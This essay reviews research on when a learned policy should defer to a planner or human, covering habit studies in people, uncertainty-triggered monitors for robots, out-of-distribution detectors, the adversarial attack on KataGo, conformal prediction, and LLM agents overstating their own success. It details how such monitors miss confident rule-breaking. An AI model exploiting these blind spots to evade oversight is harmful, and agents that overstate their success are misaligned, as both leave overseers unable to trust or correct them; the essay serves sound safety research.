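If certainty alone decided which system is in control, raising the stakes would make no difference. Kool, Gershman and Cushman tested this in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017). Each round of their task began in one of two starting positions, chosen at random. Both positions offered a choice between the same two destinations, where the rewards drifted over time. A person who planned could find a good reward from one position and head for it from the other. A habit learned in one position did not carry over to the other, so the researchers could use people's choices to estimate how much those people were planning.

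At the start of each round, a cue indicated whether the rewards would be normal or five times as large, and people planned more when the rewards were larger. The researchers repeated the test with an older task in which planning earns no more than habit, and larger rewards had no effect. People apparently considered how much they would gain from planning in that task, rather than thinking harder whenever more money was involved.

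In a later review, *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) argue that the models of Daw and of Lee cannot explain this result, because multiplying a reward by five doesn't change the accuracy of either system's predictions. They add that the model of Keramati and colleagues can't immediately explain it either, since it also depends on uncertainty in the habit system. This second criticism seems weaker, because if the cue made all the stored values five times as large, the estimated gain from planning would also be five times as large, while the cost of planning, which depends on average past reward, would rise by less.

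The result is good evidence that a working decision-maker can take stakes into account when deciding whether to plan. But people in this experiment did not have to recognise the stakes, since a cue showed the stakes before every choice. The high stakes were also larger winnings, not injuries or broken rules.

Kool and colleagues suggest that people learn from experience how much reward each system brings in a given task, subtract an amount for the effort of planning, and favour the system with the higher result. This method avoids a regress in which deciding whether to plan would itself take planning. However, it would protect poorly against rare accidents, because someone who has crossed a lane safely a thousand times has a thousand experiences in which planning brought no benefit.

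### The trouble with making habits in people

The rat results suggest that more practice should make people less sensitive to devaluation, and one experiment found this (Tricomi et al., 2009). Thirty-one people pressed keys for snacks and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one.

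De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through longer training and failed each time. In one experiment, people trained for either 6 or 99 trials to press foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. The researchers then disconnected one wrist and told them. Longer training did not make people more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist. Two of the other attempts repeated the snack experiment.

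Researchers disagreed about what later failures meant. Two other research groups also found no effect of longer training in the snack task, but argued that many people had already formed habits after a single day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation, that some people still wanted the snack. They replaced the snacks with money and made one outcome cost money instead of earning it. Of 107 people, 71 clearly cut back on the response that now lost money. These 71 included 77% of the people with three days of training and 56% of those with one day, the opposite of what habit theory predicts. People who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued outcome as less unpleasant, so some had probably misunderstood the instructions.

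*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviewed experiments on actions prompted by a cue and found a related pattern. Weak devaluation of the outcome, such as letting people eat their fill, left these actions unchanged, but strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted them. People may therefore return to deliberate control when they know that the consequences are bad enough.

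Habits appear more readily when people have to respond fast. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had 22 people practise pressing a key for each of four symbols, over 4,000 trials in four days. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two symbols. With no time limit, people learned the new keys in about 44 trials, hardly more than the 40 they needed after minimal practice. But when they had to answer about 300 to 600 milliseconds after seeing a symbol, they often pressed the old key. In the first 300 milliseconds after an accurate answer became possible, these errors were 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice.

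Hardwick and colleagues explain this as a race. The brain prepares the habitual response first, at time T_A, and replaces it with the correct one at a later time, T_B. If T_A is 400 milliseconds and T_B is 600, a person who responds at 500 gives the habitual response, and one who responds at 700 gives the correct one. The second person's brain also prepared the habitual response, but replaced it before they responded.

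Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, got a similar result without forcing people to hurry. People trained for 600 trials made more early slips towards the old response than people trained for 200. Under the changed rule, first errors also came faster than first correct answers. Participants could correct themselves, and the difference between the groups had largely disappeared two to three seconds into each response period. A fast error is some evidence that a person acted without hesitation, though the experiment did not measure confidence.

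Time pressure doesn't reveal habits in every test. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same training, with 1,440 trials per person over six days. Under time pressure, old habits appeared when people had to switch to a different response, but not when they had to withhold a response to a devalued outcome. Stopping at the painted line is closer to withholding, so the switching experiments may overstate how strongly habit would interfere with stopping.

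Everyday mistakes fit the idea of a race between responses. The psychologist James Reason described "strong-but-wrong" slips, in which a well-practised action replaces the intended one, typically when a person is in familiar surroundings and thinking about something else. For example, someone who means to stop at a shop on the way home may drive straight past it. Drivers can also pay less attention on roads they know. Yanko and Spalek (2013) found that people who had practised a route in a driving simulator reacted more slowly to sudden events than people new to it.

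### How closely a trained policy resembles a habit

A policy that learned from reward resembles the cache, because both keep the results of past rewards without a record of what produced them. A distilled policy, which copies actions and need not store values, is closer to the habits described by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) in *Habits without Values*. Their model strengthens an action each time the animal performs it, whatever the outcome, and it also reproduces insensitivity to devaluation. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, found support for this idea in people. The more often people made a choice in training, the stronger their habit was in the test, and this kind of habit had little relation to measures based on value. If habits form by repetition alone, an unsafe action could become habitual without earning more reward than a safe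 one.

Devaluation is a good parallel for a rule that changes after training, because the rat's lever press was useful when the rat learned it and became a mistake only when the food changed. The parallel is weaker for a robot that learned from faulty examples or a faulty reward to cross the lane without stopping, because that robot never learned the right behaviour.

The arbitration rules also differ. Daw and colleagues' 2005 model compares the uncertainty of both controllers, so a planner with very good information can take over even when the habit system's uncertainty is low. The uncertainty triggers in current AI systems measure only the policy's uncertainty, so the planner's knowledge doesn't affect which one takes control. The 2005 model also retains some uncertainty in case the world changes. An ensemble doesn't do this unless its designers build it in, and its disagreement can keep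 shrinking as it retrains on familiar data.

People have a further protection that many of these AI systems lack. In Hardwick's account, the slower process runs while the habit prepares its response, and replaces the habit if it finishes in time. The planner in PACT also runs in the background, but a planner triggered by uncertainty has not started when a confident policy acts. Giving the warehouse robot another second at the painted line would then not help, because no planner would be checking the crossing during that time.

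## What do experiments find when unfamiliarity and danger are measured separately?

Researchers who teach robots by demonstration need a rule for when a partly trained robot should hand control back to its teacher. Their early rules treated unfamiliar states as the dangerous ones. Later experiments tested how closely unfamiliarity and danger are related by estimating danger separately or counting errors directly.

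### The assumption that familiar states are safe

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, wanted to make DAgger safer, since a student policy that acts during its own training can get the robot into trouble. Their student, an ensemble, keeps control only while it meets two conditions:

discrepancy: ‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ

doubt: σ² ≤ χ

Here ā is the ensemble's average action, a* is the expert's action and σ² is the variance across the networks. The thresholds τ and χ are set by hand. *DropoutDAgger* (2017), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, measured uncertainty with dropout.

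At the forklift lane the robot's doubt is 0.007, so it passes the doubt rule. But the expert would stop, so the discrepancy is (1.5 − 0)² = 2.25. If τ is 1, for example, the expert takes over before the robot crosses. The discrepancy rule therefore prevents this confident violation, but, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out, it needs an expert action at every time step. Uncertainty triggers are meant to avoid that requirement, so they keep only the doubt rule.

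Menda and colleagues treated doubt as a sign of danger because experts usually keep well away from failure, so a state unlike any in their demonstrations is more likely to be close to failure. In tests with a simulated pendulum and a running robot, the doubt rule alone did better than the discrepancy rule alone. On the pendulum, the discrepancy rule let the student act wherever it agreed with the expert, often in dangerous regions, while the doubt rule kept it near familiar states.

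Menda and colleagues acknowledge that the doubt rule allows arbitrarily large departures from the expert's action in familiar states, and that these states can still lead to unsafe ones. They also propose relaxing the "conflation of safety and familiarity" in future work, because some tasks have bottleneck states, such as the forklift lane, where the expert must often pass close to danger to reach the goal.

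The next step was to learn the uncertainty threshold from people. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, had a human driver watch a learning car and take over whenever the car seemed unsafe. They recorded the ensemble's uncertainty at each takeover and set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, describe the underlying idea as treating policy uncertainty as "inversely proportional to safety".

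Kelly and colleagues then tested whether the threshold was meaningful. In simulation, they started the trained car in states above and below the threshold, on a two-lane road where it had to weave between stationary cars.

| Starting state | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt below the threshold | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.6 seconds |
| Doubt above the threshold | 7.533 | 12.092 | 3.7 seconds |

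Collisions were twelve times as frequent when the car started in a high-doubt state, which is good evidence that doubt works as a warning sign. But cars that started with low doubt still hit something about once every 1.6 kilometres, which is not safe. If these rates held in ordinary driving, and more than about 93% of the distance came from low-doubt starts, most collisions would come from those starts too. Some of those cars may have drifted into high-doubt states before they crashed, and a trigger running all the time could then have helped. The experiment sorted only the starting states by doubt, so it doesn't show how many collisions happened while doubt was low.

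Learning the threshold from people's takeovers doesn't solve the problem at the forklift lane. Suppose a supervisor takes over three times, on the wet ramp at a doubt of 0.43, at the spilled carton at 0.40 and at the forklift lane at 0.007. The threshold is the average of these values, about 0.28, so the lane still counts as "safe" even though the takeover there helped set the threshold. The supervisor's correction also goes into the training data and may well teach the policy to stop at the lane, but the threshold would still miss the next hazard where the policy's doubt is low.

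Ablett and colleagues compared an ensemble's uncertainty with a network trained on data that included the robot's failures. The network learned to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the robot's, and it predicted failure when the robot's behaviour had looked unlike the expert's for enough consecutive steps. They tested both methods on three simulated tasks of pushing and placing objects, with 200 runs at each of several stages of training. Uncertainty predicted failure better in some cases, and the network did in others. Raising an alarm whenever either method predicted failure generally gave at least reasonable results. The two signals therefore seem to contain different information, although Ablett and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for combining them was crude.

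### A separate signal for familiar but unforgiving states

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, built their system around bottlenecks. Their examples are a robot moving a fork close to a person's mouth, or putting an object on a shelf without disturbing the things beside it. The robot may have been in such a state many times and still have little room for error. ThriftyDAgger therefore measures two things. Novelty is the variance of an ensemble's actions, averaged over their components. Risk is

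Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

where Q is a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will reach its goal after taking action a in state s, discounted so that later success counts for less. The robot calls a person if either novelty or risk is too high. It gets control back only when its action is close to the person's and its risk has fallen below a stricter limit.

The two signals also complement each other. Hoque and colleagues trust the risk estimate only near the states it was trained on, so they rely on novelty everywhere else. They set both thresholds from a budget. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is set so that 1% of visited states exceed it.

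In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Both the grasp and the placement were bottlenecks. Hoque and colleagues trained the full system and two other versions, each with one signal removed. They tested each trained policy alone and then with a person available to help.

| Signals | Success without help | Success with help | Calls for help per successful run |
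|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.35 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 1.39 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 0.33 |

The result without help, 73 against 49, is the most solid one here, but it is easy to misread because no signal was active during that test. The signals were used earlier to choose when a person would take over and give the policy something new to learn from. The result shows that a robot learns more from help in both unfamiliar and risky states than from help in only one kind.

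The runs with help are more relevant to the question of when to plan, and their results favor uncertainty triggers more than one might expect. Both reduced versions succeeded 49% of the time without help. Help triggered by novelty raised that to 90%, while help triggered by risk raised it only to 60%. The version with only the risk signal rarely asked for help, perhaps because its estimates were poor in unfamiliar states. With 20 runs each, the gap between 18 and 20 successes could easily be chance. If a designer could use only one of these signals for this task, novelty would be the better choice.

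The combination also worked well when the human supervisors had a second task. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 for the next best methods. On a real surgical robot routing a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 runs without human help and in all 15 with it.

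These experiments measure only whether the robot finished its task. A robot can fail harmlessly, as when a ring gets wedged against the cylinder, and it can break a guardrail while completing its task perfectly. The risk signal has the same limitation. Suppose the warehouse robot is 50 steps from the packing table when it reaches the painted line, it is certain to arrive, and each step of delay multiplies Q by 0.99. Rolling on gives Q = 0.99⁵⁰, or a risk of 0.39. Stopping for five steps gives Q = 0.99⁵⁵, or a risk of 0.42. By this measure, obeying the rule is slightly riskier. Adding a danger signal helps at the lane only if the signal predicts violations.

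### Counting violations in a fleet

A year later, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, used a signal of that kind. They studied how to share a few human supervisors among many robots, and they defined risk as the probability of violating a constraint. A safety critic, a separate model that estimates the chance that an action will lead to a violation, learned this from recorded violations. Their method, C.U.R., gives help in a fixed order. Robots that have already violated a constraint and are stuck come first, then robots whose uncertainty is above a threshold, then robots that the safety critic considers at risk. (Early in training it leaves stuck robots idle, so that people can spend their time teaching.)

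One experiment simulated 100 robots and 10 supervisors on three tasks, using fully trained policies as the supervisors. A two-legged robot and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling, and a robot hand had to turn a cube without dropping it. On all three, C.U.R. completed more tasks than every alternative, including a method that used uncertainty and resets but no risk estimate. It achieved up to 8.8 times as much reward per unit of human effort.

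The results on violations are less favorable to C.U.R. Each violation requires a person to reset the robot, so the number of resets roughly measures the number of violations. C.U.R. generally needed fewer resets than the other methods, but it needed more on the cube task. Hoque and colleagues suspect that the robots couldn't master this task in the time available, so each prompt reset gave a robot another chance to drop the cube. Counting violations per attempt would separate that effect from the quality of the risk signal.

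The experiment on real hardware, with four robot arms pushing blocks and two remote supervisors, favoured C.U.R. by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues give two likely reasons for this small margin. A safety critic is harder to train on camera images. Uncertainty was also a worse guide with real people. They may choose any of several equally good pushes, so the robot was often unsure when almost nothing was at stake, the opposite of the forklift lane.

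These comparisons don't isolate the value of the risk signal, because C.U.R. also differs from the uncertainty-based method in its order of priorities and its opening phase. C.U.R. ranks uncertainty above risk. In a warehouse with ten supervisors, ten robots that are uncertain about spilled cartons in empty aisles would occupy all of them, and a confident robot rolling towards the forklift lane would get no help even if the safety critic gave it a high score. This may be a sensible order for a fleet that should get as much work as possible out of each hour of human time, which is the objective Hoque and colleagues chose. They mention minimising violations as a different objective that a safety-critical fleet might prefer.

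### What a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss

In these robot experiments, a weak result for the uncertainty signal might only mean that the ensemble measured unfamiliarity badly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) ruled this out in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by telling the detector which inputs were unfamiliar. They used image classifiers, for which a researcher can know exactly which inputs are unfamiliar and which predictions are wrong.

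Guérin and colleagues took three standard image collections and paired each with nine sets of unfamiliar images, making 27 datasets. Three of the nine sets contained objects from categories the network had never learned, three contained familiar objects in altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated), and three contained images that an attacker had altered to cause mistakes. They used two networks for each dataset, for a total of 54 test cases. They then simulated a perfect detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, and counted how many of the network's errors it removed.

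New categories are the easiest case for such a detector, because the network always misclassifies an object that belongs to none of its categories. Even there, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. It did worse on the altered images and the attacks. All the errors it missed were on familiar images.

As with the warehouse robot's trigger, the share of errors that a perfect detector of new images misses depends heavily on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) reports the accuracy of networks with the same pretrained weights on familiar test images. One network was right 93% of the time on a collection with 10 categories and 73% of the time on one with 100. If it were given 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 from new categories, a perfect detector would remove all 10,000 errors on the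 new images but none of the errors on the familiar ones. It would miss 700 errors with the 10-category collection, or 6.5% of the total, and 2,700 with the 100-category collection, or 21%. If the 10-category test had 10,000 familiar images but only 100 new ones, the network would make 800 errors and the detector would miss 700 of them, or 88%.

A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would also reject many correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the images moderately, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so a detector that rejected all of these images would throw away four correct answers for every wrong one. They conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, not by how well it detects unfamiliarity. When they compared six real monitors, Outside-the-Box clearly caught the most errors, but it didn't stand out when they scored the monitors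 on detecting unfamiliar images.

Engineers normally include the training images a network gets wrong among the examples of "normal" they give a monitor. One network got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and leaving those out raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in false alarms. Fast-TD-MPC seems to have had the same problem on a larger scale, when its set of familiar states included states from failed attempts.

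A review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, includes gaps of this kind in its diagram of a model's operating region, as holes where training went wrong. One example is a traffic sign that a network failed to learn because its designers tuned training for the best overall score. The review counts these holes as out-of-distribution for the model. That usage is reasonable, but a detector that compares new inputs with the training data would still not flag the sign.

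Guérin and colleagues measured errors rather than harm, so calling a cat a dog counts as much as missing a stop sign would.

### Erratic failures and smooth ones

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides robot policy failures into two kinds. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps switching between different actions, and the robot may jitter or knock things over. In a task progression failure, the policy "confidently and consistently" takes actions that don't solve the task, such as placing an object neatly in the wrong spot. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) keeps the same division.

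Their monitor, Sentinel, has a separate detector for each. The policies they studied plan a short sequence of actions, carry out part of it and plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. The first detector, STAC, measures how much the two plans differ where they overlap and adds up the differences over the run:

η = Σ D(old plan, new plan)

If the warehouse robot keeps switching between plans to pass a spilled carton on the left and on the right, η climbs quickly. STAC raises an alarm when η exceeds a level that 95% of successful test runs stay below. For smooth failures, Sentinel gives a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) a video of the robot, a description of the task and the time limit, and prompts it to judge whether the robot is making progress.

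Agia and colleagues tested both detectors in simulation, where two robots had to close a box or cover an object, and on a real robot pushing a chair.

| Test | STAC alone | Sentinel (both detectors) |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic failures, closing a box | 99% detected | 100% detected |
| Smooth failures, closing a box and covering an object | 44% detected | 93% detected |
| Failures of a real robot pushing a chair | 80% detected | 100% detected |

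The drop from 99% to 44% is the clearest sign in these experiments that a monitor that is excellent at catching failures when a policy is uncertain can be poor at catching them when the policy is confident. Adding the video check caught most of the missed failures but raised the false alarm rate by 7%. The chair test had only ten failures and ten successes, so its percentages are rough.

However, STAC doesn't measure the same thing as an uncertainty trigger, because a policy can stick to one plan while an ensemble trained on the same data disagrees about it. Agia and colleagues also produced most of the failures by moving or resizing objects beyond anything in the demonstrations. Those states were unfamiliar, so an ensemble might have flagged some of the smooth failures. The 44% is evidence about smoothness, not a measured rate of confident violations.

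The box experiment also included detectors that measure unfamiliarity by comparing what the robot observes with its successful runs. When the boxes had new sizes, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time, but three such detectors raised an alarm on every run, whether the robot succeeded or failed. A detector based on the spread of the policy's proposed actions rarely gave a false alarm, but it caught only about a quarter of the erratic failures across familiar and unfamiliar boxes.

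Sentinel divides failures between its two detectors according to how quickly they need a response. Agia and colleagues argue that erratic failures need a fast response, while smooth failures unfold slowly and can wait. That suits a robot that has stalled or drifted off course, but some smooth failures are urgent. GPT-4o, the model they used for most of the video checks, took 14 seconds on average to reply, and a warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 21 metres in that time. If the robot crosses the forklift lane without stopping, its failure is both smooth and urgent, and neither detector was built for that combination. Newer models may answer much faster, but the question they are asked would also have to change, because a robot crossing the lane towards the packing table is still making progress on its task. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their two categories may not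 cover every failure.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tried to reduce false alarms. Their system, FIPER, tries to predict failures using two scores. For unfamiliarity, it trains one network to copy the outputs of another, randomly initialised network on observations from successful runs. The copy is less accurate on new observations, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an observation is. For uncertainty, FIPER samples a batch of possible action sequences and measures their entropy, or how widely they scatter. It predicts a failure only if both scores stay high over a short window. In five simulated and real environments, Römer and colleagues found that this gave earlier and more accurate warnings than previous methods, because a robot in an unfamiliar situation often succeeds when its sampled actions are similar.

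ThriftyDAgger raises an alarm when either of its signals is high, while FIPER raises one only when both of its signals are high. Requiring both is a sensible way to reduce false alarms when detecting ordinary failures. But it makes confident violations harder to detect, because low uncertainty about the action can prevent an alarm even in a state the policy has never seen.

Like Agia and colleagues, Römer and colleagues calibrate their thresholds on successful runs, so the thresholds depend heavily on what counts as success. If the warehouse's engineers count every delivery as a success, unsafe crossings become part of normal behaviour, as they would in Fast-TD-MPC's familiar set. If the engineers leave those runs out, FIPER's first score might mark a fast crossing as unusual, but the alarm still wouldn't go off unless the policy was also uncertain.

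## Would better uncertainty estimates close the gap?

In response to the evidence so far, a defender of uncertainty triggers could reasonably argue that a policy shouldn't be 99.9% confident when it breaks a rule, so engineers should fix the estimate and keep the trigger. On this view, every confident violation is a failure of calibration. A calibrated model is right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%, in 60% where its confidence is 60%, and so on.

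Better uncertainty estimates would close the gap for some violations. If the warehouse robot had an accurate estimate of the probability that it would break the rule at the painted line, and the trigger weighed that probability against the harm, the robot would plan there. But most current triggers estimate something other than the probability of breaking a rule.

### What a calibrated policy is right about

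Suppose the robot learns from recordings of 1,000 crossings by human drivers, and in 980 of them the driver rolled over the line. A calibrated policy gives rolling a probability of 98%, and drivers in new recordings do roll 98% of the time. The estimate is accurate about what drivers do, but the action it rates most likely always breaks the rule. Better calibration can't lower the policy's confidence because the estimate is already correct.

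A guardrail needs a different probability, the chance that a given action in a given state breaks the rule. A model can learn this only from examples that someone has labelled as violations or as safe. This takes many labels when the stakes are high. A supervisor would need to check about 30,000 crossings and find no violations to show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.01%.

A calibrated estimate can also be useless. Suppose the robot makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them at the lane, and breaks the rule in 50 of those 100 and in none of the others. A model that assigns a 0.5% risk to every decision is perfectly calibrated, since 50 of the 10,000 decisions are violations. But a trigger that receives only this number has to plan every time or never. The model lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher risks to the cases that go wrong. Researchers often measure discrimination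 with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

### Mistakes that a whole ensemble shares

Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal a mistake only if the networks don't all make the same one. Suppose each of five networks chooses the wrong action in 1% of situations. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong together in about one in ten billion situations. If they all learned the same error from the same data, they are wrong together in 1% of situations and don't disagree in any of them. Real ensembles fall between these two cases.

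*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tests how much an ensemble helps in places the agent has never seen. In the first experiments, agents had to cross small grids to reach a goal without stepping on lava. An ordinary agent still stepped on lava in some new grids after training on 1,000 others. Averaging the outputs of nine networks made this much rarer. In one grid, a network acting alone would have moved into the lava, but the error was not shared across the ensemble, so the average avoided it.

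A "blocker", a separate classifier trained on recorded catastrophes, also reduced these accidents by vetoing any action it predicted would end in lava. It estimated the right probability, that of a catastrophe, from labelled violations. But it stopped the agent from finishing some grids, possibly because it raised too many false alarms.

The results were weaker in a simplified version of CoinRun in which lava was the only hazard. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on the same levels and combined them by majority vote or by averaging, but neither method significantly reduced falls into the lava on new levels. The researchers suspect this is because an agent in CoinRun lands in the lava a few steps after it jumps.

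The ensemble's disagreement still helped predict a fall. For agents trained on ten levels, adding the spread of the five agents' value estimates to their average improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less over ten steps, and less for agents trained on 25 levels. But one step before the fall, the agent is already in the air, so calling a planner then couldn't keep it out of the lava.

Planning doesn't always expose a shared mistake either. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches ahead using those estimates. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent through repeated play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It otherwise plays so badly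 that human amateurs beat it. In the games KataGo lost to this opponent, it typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and searching ten million takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows are based on 50 games each. Extra search clearly helped, but most of the problem remained, probably because the search evaluates future positions with the same network that gets the rings wrong. If the warehouse robot's planner relied on a world model with the same errors as the policy, calling the planner would help just as little.

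One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned from the game records how to exploit KataGo's mistake and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people have exploited the same mistake in ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai, which were built separately from KataGo. An ensemble of all five programs might well have agreed on the wrong evaluation, though nobody ran that test.

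Labelled examples helped but did not fix the problem. In December 2022, KataGo's developer set a small share of its training games to start from ring positions, and the original attacker soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and broke all of them. The first was KataGo's May 2024 version, which had much more training on ring positions. A new attacker won 56% of games against it, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The second defence trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. A fresh attacker beat the final defender in 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. The third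 defence, a program built on a different kind of network called a vision transformer, lost 78% of games.

This evidence applies only partly to the warehouse. Ring positions are unusual, and KataGo reaches them because an opponent steers it there, so its confident errors occur in unfamiliar states. No opponent searches for the warehouse robot's weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack took few resources, and a painted line is more like a fixed attack than an opponent that keeps learning. Training on labelled crossings may therefore work well for hazards that engineers already know about.

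### A 95% guarantee that fails at the lane

Conformal prediction is a method for turning a model's outputs into ranges with a guaranteed hit rate. Suppose engineers want a range that contains the speed a safe planner would choose. They collect n situations in which they know the planner's speed, measure the policy's error in each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage they take the error at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q. The range is then the policy's speed plus or minus q. If new situations come from the same mix as the n examples, then

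P(the planner's speed is in the range) ≥ 0.95

This holds however bad the policy is, because a bad policy gets a wide range. A trigger could call the planner whenever the range is too wide to act on.

The probability is an average over all situations, so a rare group can fall almost entirely into the remaining 5%. Say n is 10,000 and 200 of the situations are at the painted line. There the planner stops but the policy rolls at 1.5 metres per second, so every error is 1.5. The other 9,800 are in empty aisles, where errors are small. The 9,501st smallest error comes from an aisle and is 0.2, so q is 0.2 everywhere. The range contains the planner's speed in about 97% of aisle situations and in none of those at the line, which gives 95% overall. At the line the range is still narrow, from 1.3 to 1.7, so the trigger doesn't fire.

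Medicine has the same problem. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that the sets of possible diagnoses produced by conformal prediction can include the correct one less often than promised for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and more often than necessary for common moles.

One remedy is to sort the errors separately for each group. The list for the painted line would then contain 200 errors of 1.5, the range would run from 0 to 3, and the trigger would fire. This is an improvement, but it works because someone has already singled out the line as needing its own guarantee. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without assumptions about how the data are distributed.

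Small groups also limit how strong the guarantee can be. With 200 examples, the sorted list can support coverage of at most 200/201, or about 99.5%. Coverage of 99.99% needs at least 9,999 examples from the line alone. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of predicting Alzheimer's progression, found that separate calibration could make the range too narrow. For one rare subgroup of patients, the range shrank to as little as a fifth of the comparison width and missed their outcomes. The paper's own method uses the range calibrated on all patients as a minimum and widens it only for subgroups that need more.

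### How well language-model agents predict their own success

The defender's reply is easy to test with agents that state their confidence as a number, because researchers can compare the number with what happens. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models write patches for 100 difficult software problems. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each patch and estimated the chance that it worked. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models for an estimate before they began command-line tasks.

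| Model | When it gave the estimate | Estimated minus actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After the attempt | 38 points (73% against 35%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After the attempt | 55 points (77% against 22%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After the attempt | 34 points (61% against 27%) |
| GLM-5.2 | Before the attempt | 13 to 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Before the attempt | 22 to 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Before the attempt | 38 to 41 points |

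The top three rows come from Kaddour and colleagues and the rest from Suvarna and colleagues, so differences between the two sets may reflect the tasks as much as the models. The strongest models of late 2026 are not among these six and may do better.

Models that report the same confidence can have very different success rates. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B each estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Both estimates would pass the 0.85 threshold that Zhang and colleagues use for their agents, though that threshold applies to single steps, not whole tasks.

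Stated confidence is still informative. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong link between confidence and accuracy on question answering, though overconfidence grew as questions became harder. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) sensibly suggests using an agent's stated confidence to rank cases, but recalibrating it before treating it as a probability.

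Recalibration can make uncertainty estimates more accurate on average without improving how they rank patches. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to fit the outcomes, the average calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But this kind of rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. The recalibrated estimates would still be only slightly better than chance at picking out the bad patches.

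A second opinion from another company's model may not help much either. Before any work began, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Kaddour and colleagues got more useful disagreement when they prompted the reviewing agents to look for bugs. The three then agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

Models don't reliably become less confident as they gain experience with a task. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new confidence estimate after every step of a long coding task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

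Another of their experiments supports the defender. Models could accept or decline jobs that paid a dollar if they succeeded and cost a dollar if they failed. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the bad decisions came mainly from estimates that were too high. Some models earned more after a few failures, but mostly because they accepted fewer jobs, and they had hardly improved at telling which jobs they could do.

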